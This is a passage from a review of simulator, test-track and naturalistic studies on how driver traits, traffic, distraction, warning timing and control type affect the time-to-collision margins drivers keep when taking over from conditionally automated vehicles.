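As with the trust ratings, a short time-to-collision may have caused the anxiety score, rather than the reverse. A driver who came within a second of hitting the wreck would probably agree afterwards that taking over made them nervous.

The overlap includes actions as well as feelings. Each of the four styles has at least one statement about speed, braking or changing lanes, which determine minimum TTC.

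Results from the Delft questionnaire suggest that questions about takeovers may predict minimum TTC better than questions about ordinary driving. Participants rated ten statements on their attitude to risk, mostly about ordinary driving, such as whether they give way to other drivers or keep enough distance from the car in front. Attitude to risk was not among the eight traits that predicted minimum TTC, but three of the four takeover styles were, even though the two sets of questions draw partly on the same inventory. Self-rated takeover skill was also among the eight, unlike self-rated general driving skill.

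That is what one would expect if answers to the takeover questions partly described the takeovers themselves. It is not proof, because questions about takeovers may be more relevant than questions about everyday driving, and the question on general skill offered only three answers. Liang and colleagues could reanalyze their data without the statements about near-crashes, speed, braking and lane changes. If the remaining statements still predicted minimum TTC, the case that style influences it would be stronger. Testing the statements about feelings would still require a different study.

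Researchers disagree about how far to rely on self-reports, even for ordinary driving. In *The value of self-report measures as indicators of driving behaviors*, Taubman-Ben-Ari, Eherenfreund-Hager and Prato compared 151 young drivers' scores on the original inventory with recordings of their everyday driving. The recordings were separate from the questionnaire, so remembering one bad moment could not affect both.

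### Neuroticism and two-stage warnings

A personality test taken before the drive avoids the problem of timing. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, used one to measure neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions and to have difficulty dealing with problems. Neuroticism is probably the closest standard personality trait to an anxious takeover style. They split 32 drivers aged 19 to 26 at the middle score, so "high" and "low" are relative to this small, young group.

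The participants played Tetris on a smartphone while the car drove at 100 km/h. A voice first asked for their attention, and then, 7 seconds before a collision, asked them to take over. The interval between the two messages was 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds, and each driver experienced all four. The hazard blocked two of the three lanes, but the road was otherwise empty.

More neurotic drivers tended to put their hands on the wheel sooner and to report poorer situation awareness, but neither overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.076 and 0.065). They reported significantly poorer awareness only with the 3-second interval (p < 0.01). Zhang and colleagues conclude that neurotic drivers take over as soon as they receive the request, whether or not they understand the situation, and would benefit from an earlier first warning.

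The evidence on takeover time is inconsistent. According to one sentence in the results, the more neurotic group responded later than the less neurotic group at the 3- and 9-second intervals, but the discussion describes the more neurotic group as fast throughout. The other results fit the discussion better, since the less neurotic drivers responded more slowly at those two intervals and the more neurotic drivers did not. If the discussion is right, more neurotic drivers respond promptly rather than hesitating, but with less awareness of their surroundings.

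Zhang and colleagues did not measure minimum TTC. A prompt response could have lengthened it, and poor awareness would have had little effect on an empty road. In heavy traffic, the same driver might start the maneuver early and then find the next lane full. Nobody crashed, and neuroticism had no significant effect on peak acceleration.

*Differences in driver takeover performance and physiological responses in conditionally automated driving* (2024) examined a similar trait, emotional instability, in 42 drivers who watched film clips that induced negative emotions and then completed a series of takeovers. Emotional instability, measured with personality questionnaires, had a significant effect on sideways control. This fits the Delft link between anxious style and steering, but it does not confirm that anxious drivers come closer to the obstacle, because steering precision and minimum TTC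 are largely separate.

### Drivers with many accidents

Past accidents might reveal a risky style without relying on drivers to describe themselves. Lin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding take-over performance of high crash risk drivers during conditionally automated driving*, divided 48 drivers into a high-risk group with three or more accidents and a lower-risk group with two or fewer. Each driver faced nine emergencies on a city road at 50 km/h. In each, a broken-down car blocked the lane, other vehicles or motorcycles were on both sides, and the time budget was 3, 4 or 5 seconds. Beforehand, drivers read the news, watched a video or had no task.

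The lower-risk drivers braked sooner, which would matter a great deal in this scenario because there was little room to steer. With a 3-second budget, a driver who starts braking after 1.5 seconds can stop short of the car by decelerating at a steady 4.6 m/s², but one who starts after 2 seconds needs 6.9 m/s². Lin and colleagues attribute the high-risk group's later braking to poorer hazard perception. They report the difference between the groups for brake reaction time rather than for minimum TTC.

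The study's abstract gives the number of accidents per driver but doesn't say whether they happened on real roads or in the simulator. With nine emergencies at such short notice, a participant could easily have crashed three times during the experiment. If Lin and colleagues counted those crashes, they sorted drivers by how badly the takeovers went and then found that the worse group braked later. Later braking would help explain the crashes, but it would not show that these drivers could have been identified in advance. If the accidents happened on real roads, the study is much better evidence for a lasting trait, though accident counts also depend on luck and on how much a person drives.

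### The same questionnaire, asked about ordinary driving

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied neuroticism, used a short Chinese version of the inventory to classify 64 drivers as aggressive or defensive. Half took part in an experiment where the warning described the situation, and the other half in one where it counted down. Each experiment also compared one-stage with two-stage warnings.

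In most conditions, defensive drivers reacted faster than aggressive drivers and handled the car more cautiously, but the difference depended on the design of the warning. When the warning had two stages, aggressive drivers reacted faster to a description of the situation than to a countdown, while defensive drivers reacted more slowly. Perhaps defensive drivers took time to think about the extra information, while aggressive drivers acted on it immediately.

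The effect of style depends on the warning, so the Delft results may apply only to warnings like the three beeps and short text message used there. Zhang and colleagues report reaction times and vehicle control but not minimum TTC separately, so it is unclear which group had the longer minimum TTC. A defensive driver who reacts early and brakes should have a relatively long one.

### Observing style in manual driving

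Two experiments avoided questionnaires altogether by watching how people drove before they used automation, and both measured minimum TTC.

In the smaller study, *Investigating the Impact of Driving Style on the Take-Over Performance* (2020), Chen, Lu and colleagues had 20 people follow another car manually. They classified 12 as normal drivers and 8 as aggressive, based on each person's hardest braking and strongest acceleration. The participants then took over from the automation with 5 or 7 seconds' notice, in some conditions after a visual search task.

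Driving style had no significant effect on minimum TTC, takeover time or sideways acceleration. Normal drivers braked harder than aggressive ones only in the most urgent condition, with 5 seconds' notice and the visual task. Chen and colleagues suggest that aggressive drivers have more practice with emergencies and so stay steadier. The difference could also be due to chance, since it was the only one found across several conditions and measures. With groups of 12 and 8 drivers, average minimum TTC would have to differ by almost one standard deviation to reach significance, so the study could have missed a large effect.

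De Winter and colleagues had a larger sample and a finer measure. They found that drivers who kept longer gaps in manual driving also had longer margins after a takeover request, which is the strongest evidence that style matters. Most participants did the takeovers on a later day than the manual drives, an average of 2.4 days later, so a bad takeover could not have influenced the measure of style.

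Drivers were also consistent in the gap they kept, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the motorway and rural drives. The gap kept on the motorway correlated slightly less strongly with minimum TTC (0.35) than the gap kept on the rural road (0.43). With fewer than 40 drivers, the true rural correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.7.

People who changed lanes slowly in manual driving also did so after a takeover request (0.66, or 0.48 after adjusting for experience). The time drivers took to put their hands on the wheel was not strongly related to any of the manual driving measures. Style seems to affect how drivers handle the car more than how quickly they respond to the warning.

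These cautious drivers also slowed down more, whereas the patient drivers at Delft may have waited at full speed. This difference could explain why only the first group's caution was associated with a longer minimum time-to-collision.

An alternative explanation is that people differ in how well they judge distances on a simulator screen, since both the manual drives and the takeovers took place in the simulator. Drivers who thought objects were closer than they were would keep a longer gap to the car ahead and leave the blocked lane earlier, even if they were no more cautious than others on a real road. Comparing the simulator gaps with gaps recorded in the participants' own cars would test this.

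### What a sound test would need

In a better test of takeover style, participants would complete the original inventory, which covers ordinary driving, some days before the simulator session and again a few weeks later. If their scores changed a lot, the inventory would be measuring a mood, and a carmaker could not use it to set a warning time months ahead. De Winter and colleagues showed that following distance was consistent between two roads, but they recorded both drives in the same visit, so even this measure still needs to be tested again on another day.

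Takeovers would also need repeating on different days and in different situations, since unreliable measurements hide real relationships. The correlation a study can expect to observe is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of style score × reliability of margin)

Reliability here is the correlation between two measurements of the same people. If it is 0.7 for the style score and 0.6 for the average margin, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.26. Researchers would need about 114 drivers, twice as many as took part at Delft, to have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level.

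They should also record the distance to vehicles in the new lane, so that an early, unchecked swerve is not mistaken for a safe takeover. Asking the Delft style questions after the drive would still be worthwhile. If those answers predicted the margin much better than those given before it, the difference would show roughly how much of the Delft result came from drivers describing what had just happened to them.

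## How much traffic, distraction and available time matter beside the driver

Even a perfect measure of takeover style would be of limited use if the situation on the road mattered far more than the driver. In a pool of 753 simulator takeovers, an earlier request or an empty road lengthened the minimum time-to-collision (TTC) by more than a second, while an age difference of sixty years changed it by about half a second. Individual drivers also differed in those data, but mostly for reasons other than age.

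### One equation for 753 takeovers

Gold (2016), in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, combined six simulator experiments with 203 drivers and fitted regression models to several outcomes, including takeover time, braking, crashes and minimum TTC. Gold, Happee and Bengler later published models built on 753 takeovers as *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018). The dissertation gives this equation for minimum TTC in seconds:

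minimum TTC = −3.326 + 0.554B + 0.0021(D − 26.42)² + 0.413 ln R + 0.175T + 0.008A − 0.123(L − 1.5)²

- B is the time budget in seconds.
- D is the traffic density in vehicles per kilometre.
- R is the number of takeovers the driver has done, including this one.
- T is the load of the non-driving task, rated from 0 to 5.
- A is the driver's age in years.
- L is the lane, from 1 (right) to 3 (left).

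For a 25-year-old in the middle lane with no task, a 7-second time budget and one earlier practice takeover, the equation gives a minimum TTC of 2.6 seconds on an empty road and 1.3 seconds with 20 vehicles per kilometre. For a 70-year-old in the same situations, it gives 3.0 and 1.6 seconds. The traffic lowers the minimum TTC by almost 1.4 seconds for either driver, while the 45-year age difference raises it by 0.36 seconds, as much as an extra 0.65 seconds of time budget would.

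The next table applies the equation to the range of each factor in the data.

| Factor | Change | Effect on minimum TTC (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget | From 5 to 7.78 seconds | +1.54 |
| Traffic density | From 0 to 20 vehicles per kilometre | −1.38 |
| Practice | From the 2nd to the 20th takeover | +0.95 |
| Non-driving task | From the lowest to the highest load | +0.88 |
| Age | From 19 to 79 years | +0.48 |
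| Lane | From the middle to the left lane | −0.25 |

The odd figure of 7.78 seconds comes from a software fault. In 192 takeovers, the speedometer showed 120 km/h while the car was travelling at 107 km/h, so drivers had more time than Gold had planned.

These effects depend on how widely the experimenters varied each factor. By Gold's effect sizes, time budget accounts for about 8% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained, practice for 3%, the task for 2% and age for 1%. Traffic density has no single comparable figure because the equation has two coefficients for it. The dissertation lists age among the main influences, but the 2018 article describes age, task and lane as explaining only a minor portion of the variance. The article's description seems fairer, since the age effect is statistically significant (p = 0.006) but small.

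Minimum time-to-collision falls by 0.90 seconds when traffic increases from zero to 10 vehicles per kilometre and by another 0.48 seconds from 10 to 20, then levels off. Gold's final crash model includes only traffic and practice. For a driver's second takeover, it gives a crash probability of 0.7% on an empty road and 11% with 10 vehicles per kilometre. Only 35 of the 753 takeovers ended in a crash, so the absence of time budget and age from the model is weak evidence that they have no effect on crashes. The simulated vehicles never made room for a driver who wanted to change lanes, as real drivers sometimes do, so the experiments may exaggerate the danger of traffic.

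The data limit what the equation can show about age. Among the takeovers that followed a visually distracting task, the oldest driver was 57 and very few were over 40. The age effect therefore comes almost entirely from older drivers who were not visually distracted, but in the Newcastle experiment reading removed older drivers' advantage. Gold's sixth experiment, on age and trust, also seems to overlap with the one in which Körber and colleagues found longer margins for older drivers, so the two results are probably not independent.

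### What remains when the situation is the same

The equation explains 51% of the variation in minimum TTC, with a root mean square error of 1.08 seconds. Gold then added a separate constant for each driver, which raised or lowered all of that driver's predictions by the same amount. This increased the variation explained to 73% and reduced the error to 0.80 seconds.

The extra 22 percentage points are a rough upper limit on what driving style, trust, driving experience and all other stable traits except age could together add in experiments like these. The true figure is probably lower. Drivers did only 3.7 takeovers each on average, so the personal shifts partly reflect chance variation. If each driver took part in only one experiment, the shifts could also reflect differences between the simulators.

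Even so, this is better evidence that the driver matters than any ranking of traits, because it does not depend on choosing the right questions. In practice, though, a car can estimate a driver's personal shift only from several of that driver's takeovers, and Gold did not investigate which characteristics explain it.

Gold also fitted separate equations for takeovers with and without braking. Age appears only in the braking equation, where an increase of fifty years adds 0.95 seconds to minimum TTC. That fits the view that older drivers have longer margins because of how they brake. However, drivers chose whether to brake, so the two sets of takeovers may differ in other ways. The situation accounted for 73% of the variation in minimum TTC when drivers did not brake and 44% when they did. Some of those who braked pressed the pedal lightly at once, while others braked as hard as they could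 after deciding that there was no way round.

In the dissertation, Gold checked the equations against 729 new takeovers, but only 336 had a minimum TTC to compare. In a new experiment with 30 drivers, the average predictions were within 0.35 seconds of the measured averages. The other comparison used an experiment by Hergeth and colleagues, in which half the drivers had practised taking over beforehand. The equations predicted 3.02 seconds for drivers with practice and 2.62 for those without, but both groups averaged 3.28. Gold attributes the error mainly to very good second takeovers by the unpractised drivers.

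These checks hardly tested the age effect, because the drivers in the new experiment were 20 to 30 years old and those in the other averaged about 30.

### Traffic and memory load in the Delft experiment

The Delft experiment is a cleaner test of traffic and distraction, because every participant faced all nine combinations of the two with the same 7-second budget. Liang and colleagues analysed the results with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which sorts all takeovers by minimum TTC, ranks them, and compares the average rank in each condition. The result is a number called H:

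H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × the sum over conditions of n(r − (N + 1)/2)²

N is the total number of takeovers, n is the number in one condition, and r is the average rank in that condition. Suppose there are two takeovers at each of three traffic densities, and the minimum TTCs are 3.1 and 2.8 seconds on an empty road, 2.6 and 2.0 in light traffic, and 1.9 and 1.5 in dense traffic. The average ranks are 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5, and H is 4.6. With three conditions, H normally has to exceed 5.99 to be significant at the 5% level, so this result is not significant even though the TTCs in the three conditions don't overlap. With 60 takeovers, 20 at each density, and still no overlap, H would be 52. A large H can therefore reflect a large difference, a large sample or both.

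In the Delft study, minimum TTC fell with traffic density (H = 31.27) and with the difficulty of the n-back memory test (H = 18.30; both p < 0.001). Dividing H by N − 1 gives a rough effect size. If the analysis included about 500 takeovers, traffic density accounted for around 6% of the variation in ranks and n-back difficulty for around 4%. Most of the variation came from something else, which could be differences between drivers or chance variation from one takeover to the next.

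Traffic had a much larger effect on the hardest braking (H = 155.98, or around 31%). Drivers braked harder in dense traffic, which probably made up for some of the time they lost looking for a gap. Minimum TTC alone would therefore understate how much more difficult traffic made the takeover. A harder n-back test did not significantly change braking or steering, so minimum TTC was shorter instead.

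The Delft result for the task contradicts Gold's equation, in which more demanding tasks went with longer margins. The Delft evidence on this point is stronger because Gold ordered the tasks partly by their outcomes. For example, Gold placed a spoken guessing game below "no task" on the load scale because drivers without a task had done worse. Several demanding tasks also appeared only in the experiment where participants did many takeovers, so some of the apparent benefit of a demanding task may be due to practice. Gold lists practice as a possible explanation, along with drivers overcompensating for the distraction.

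In Gold's data, having the eyes off the road before the request also had no significant effect once the other factors were in the model (p = 0.71). Looking away may still be harmful. The shortest time budget always came with a visual task, so their effects are hard to separate, and Happee and colleagues found shorter margins after a visual task than after a spoken one.

### Quick drivers and early warnings

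The rise in minimum TTC with the takeover buffer, which Liang and colleagues found up to about 4 seconds (H = 44.61), is partly arithmetic. The time budget was always 7 seconds, so a longer buffer simply meant a quicker response. If a driver keeps a constant speed, then:

minimum TTC = takeover buffer − time needed to leave the lane

The levelling-off beyond 4 seconds reflects how drivers behaved, since arithmetic alone would have kept the margin growing. But the result doesn't show what would happen if the car gave everyone more time. The drivers with a 6-second buffer at Delft had responded within a second, and they may be unusual in other ways.

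Gold's data are more useful here because the time budget varied. Each additional second added 0.55 seconds to minimum TTC. Gold describes the gain as almost a second, but the coefficient does not support that. According to Gold's equation for takeover time, drivers also started to act 0.33 seconds later for each additional second. They therefore used about a third of the extra time before acting and a small part on the manoeuvre, and kept just over half as a margin. Gold expects the benefit to shrink for budgets above the 5 to 8 seconds in the data.

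### Pedal, steering wheel or button

Carmakers can also change the margin by choosing which control switches off the automation. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, tested 30 Norwegian drivers aged 23 to 38 in a simulator. The car was travelling at 110 km/h when two crashed vehicles came into view 150 metres ahead on a bend, leaving a time budget of 5 seconds. A third of the drivers could take over only with the pedals, a third only by turning the wheel and a third only by pressing a button. Each driver faced the emergency once.

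| Control | Mean takeover time (s) | Mean minimum TTC (s) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals | 1.04 | 3.07 | 0 |
| Steering wheel | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1 |
| Button | 2.49 | 1.35 | 3 |

Minimum TTC differed by 1.72 seconds between pedals and button, more than three times the effect of a sixty-year age difference in Gold's equation. The type of control explained about 37% of the variation in minimum TTC, but the exact percentage is uncertain because only ten drivers used each control.

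Drivers with pedals resumed control 1.45 seconds sooner than those with the button, which seems to account for most of their longer margin. Karimi and colleagues suggest that drivers had to search for the unfamiliar button under stress. Pressing the brake also slows the car at once, whereas pressing the button only returns control.

Minimum time-to-collision did not differ significantly between the steering wheel and the button. The button's average was lower because three drivers who used it crashed, and the researchers scored each collision as zero. Without those zeros, the two averages would be almost equal, at about 2.0 and 1.9 seconds.

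These results complicate comparisons between experiments. Participants at Delft had to press a button before they could drive, whereas in many other simulators any firm steering or braking ends the automation. Familiarity with assistance systems could matter more where drivers have to find a button, but nobody has tested this with minimum TTC.

### A time budget that adapts to the driver

Since one warning time does not suit everybody, Liang and colleagues propose that the car should choose it afresh for each takeover. The car would predict how long the driver will take to respond and add a fixed buffer:

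- If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, the buffer is 6.35 seconds.
- If it is longer than 3 seconds, the buffer is 5.30 seconds.

For a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.5 seconds, the time budget would be 8.85 seconds. At 100 km/h, the request would come about 246 metres before the obstacle, rather than 194 metres with a fixed 7-second budget, so the car's sensors would have to recognise the problem about 50 metres earlier. Liang and colleagues accept that this is impossible when another vehicle suddenly cuts in, and intend the rule for less urgent takeovers.

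Because the buffer drops suddenly, some drivers predicted to be slower would get less time than faster ones. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, but one with a prediction of 3.1 seconds would get only 8.40. A driver would need a prediction above 4.05 seconds to get more than 9.35 seconds. Liang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to drivers' preferences (time budget = 6.14 + 0.86 × takeover time), which would avoid this problem.

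After each takeover, participants said how much more or less time they would have preferred, and both versions are based on these answers. The two-step rule matched their preferences with an average error 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget. But drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds would probably have come closer too. Liang and colleagues also seem to have used the drivers' measured takeover times in this comparison. A real car would have to predict these times, and the predictions would often be wrong.

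No participant drove with an adaptive budget, so its effect on minimum TTC is unknown. Nobody crashed with the 7-second budget, and participants preferred more time mainly because they wanted less stress. Warning too early may also have a drawback, because drivers can come to treat the request as a false alarm.

Data about the driver's traits would do little to improve the rule's predicted takeover time, since traits explained only about 1% of its variation in the Delft companion study. Such data are more promising for setting the preferred buffer. Liang and colleagues found earlier that women rated the same time budget as more sufficient than men did, and suggest that other stable characteristics may also shape the preference. But drivers who want a longer warning do not necessarily come closer to the obstacle without one. If the aim is a longer minimum TTC, Gold's results suggest that data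 on a regular driver's previous takeovers would be more useful than the driver's age.

### Takeovers in real cars

All these figures come from simulators, where drivers face no physical danger. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) warns that its simulator reaction times may be shorter than real ones, because real drivers would go much longer between requests and would not be expecting one. Gold considers simulators well suited to comparing conditions but less suited to establishing absolute values. On that view, the finding that traffic matters more than age may well carry over to the road, but the 1.4-second figure for traffic may not.

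Experiments on test tracks avoid part of the problem by using a hidden driver in the back seat, who controls the car while the participant believes it is driving itself. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, tested 36 members of the public in this way at 60 km/h. Participants played Tetris, watched a documentary, or read a text and typed a summary. They took an average of 5.7 seconds to switch off the automation after Tetris and about 7 seconds after either of the other tasks. Five participants took more than 10 seconds at least once, and an approved car may begin to stop by itself after 10 seconds.

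Those times are about twice as long as in a typical simulator experiment. Much of the difference arises because Shi and Bengler timed a button press, while most simulator studies time the first steering or braking. The drivers also had no sign of danger when the request came. In one hidden-driver experiment that Shi and Bengler cite, the mean takeover time was 3.62 seconds on a track and 3.58 seconds in real traffic. A test track may therefore be a fair substitute for the road, at least for takeover time.

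After the third takeover in Shi and Bengler's study, the car in front swerved aside and revealed an inflatable car in the lane. They calculated TTC at the moment the participant's car had completely left the lane, much as Happee and colleagues recommend. TTC did not differ significantly between the three tasks (p = 0.304) or between day and night, and accounting for annual distance driven did not change this. But only 24 drivers had usable values, so the test could have missed a sizeable effect.

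One participant would have hit the inflatable car if the hidden driver had not stepped in. Another had pushed the seat back to type and could not reach the pedals, so they pulled it forward with one hand while steering around the obstacle with the other, without looking in a side mirror. Simulator participants who sit ready at the wheel can already reach the pedals, and a questionnaire about driving style would not predict this problem.

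### Warning drivers before they can see the danger

In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) also used a hidden driver and an inflatable car, this time on a rural test track at 70 km/h. They compared 33 people who took over from automation with 15 who used adaptive cruise control. The request came either 9 or 18 seconds before the obstacle, which stayed hidden behind the car in front until about 3 seconds before impact. Drivers took over by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds.

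Nobody crashed. Drivers with the late request switched off the automation after 4.4 seconds on average and began to steer 2.5 seconds before they would have reached the obstacle. Those with the early request switched it off after 5.0 seconds and began to steer 3.2 seconds before the obstacle. The cruise-control group began to steer 2.8 seconds before it. The steering figures are TTC at the start of steering, so they are not comparable with a minimum TTC measured when the car has left the lane.

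Doubling the warning time from 9 to 18 seconds delayed the takeover by only about 0.6 seconds. A formula based mainly on simulator experiments would predict a delay of 2.4 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who can already see an obstacle wait until they need to act, whereas drivers who see no danger respond to the request itself. Drivers spent most of the extra time looking at the road. Of the 16 drivers given the early request, 12 noticed the obstacle when it first came briefly into view from the top of a hill, compared with 6 of the 17 given the late request.

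Automation also delayed steering less on the track than in simulators. An earlier simulator experiment found that drivers began steering 0.9 to 1.5 seconds later after automation than in manual driving. On the track, drivers who received the late request began steering only about 0.3 seconds later than the cruise-control group, a difference that could be due to chance. They had time to put down their phones and take hold of the wheel before the obstacle appeared. In the standard simulator experiment, the request and the obstacle appear together, so getting ready takes time that drivers need to avoid the crash.

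Three drivers with the early request needed 10 seconds or more to take over, which the averages don't show. Two of them failed to hold the buttons properly at the first attempt, and the third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. With a 9-second warning, all three would probably have reacted too late or crashed.

In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023), 30 participants each received four requests on public roads, and all of them switched off the automation within 10 seconds. Their response was more strongly related to where they were looking when the request came than to how many requests they had already had, but in simulators practice has been one of the strongest influences.

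### Minimum TTC in everyday traffic

Researchers can't ethically put a surprise obstacle in front of people on a public road, but they can analyse how people drive their own cars. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from assisted driving. The cars had Level 2 systems, and the drivers often took over without a request, so the results apply only indirectly to Level 3.

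In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, minimum TTC was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, TTC reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch on average. This shows that on real roads too, the most dangerous moment often comes after the driver has responded. It doesn't show that taking over made things worse, since drivers may have stepped in because the gap was shrinking, and braking takes time to work.

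There are 45 recordings per driver on average, compared with 3.7 takeovers per driver in Gold's data. Wang and Zhou label each recording with a driver identifier, so researchers could check whether the same people keep longer margins month after month. To find out why, researchers would need drivers' ages or questionnaire scores, which the published files do not include.
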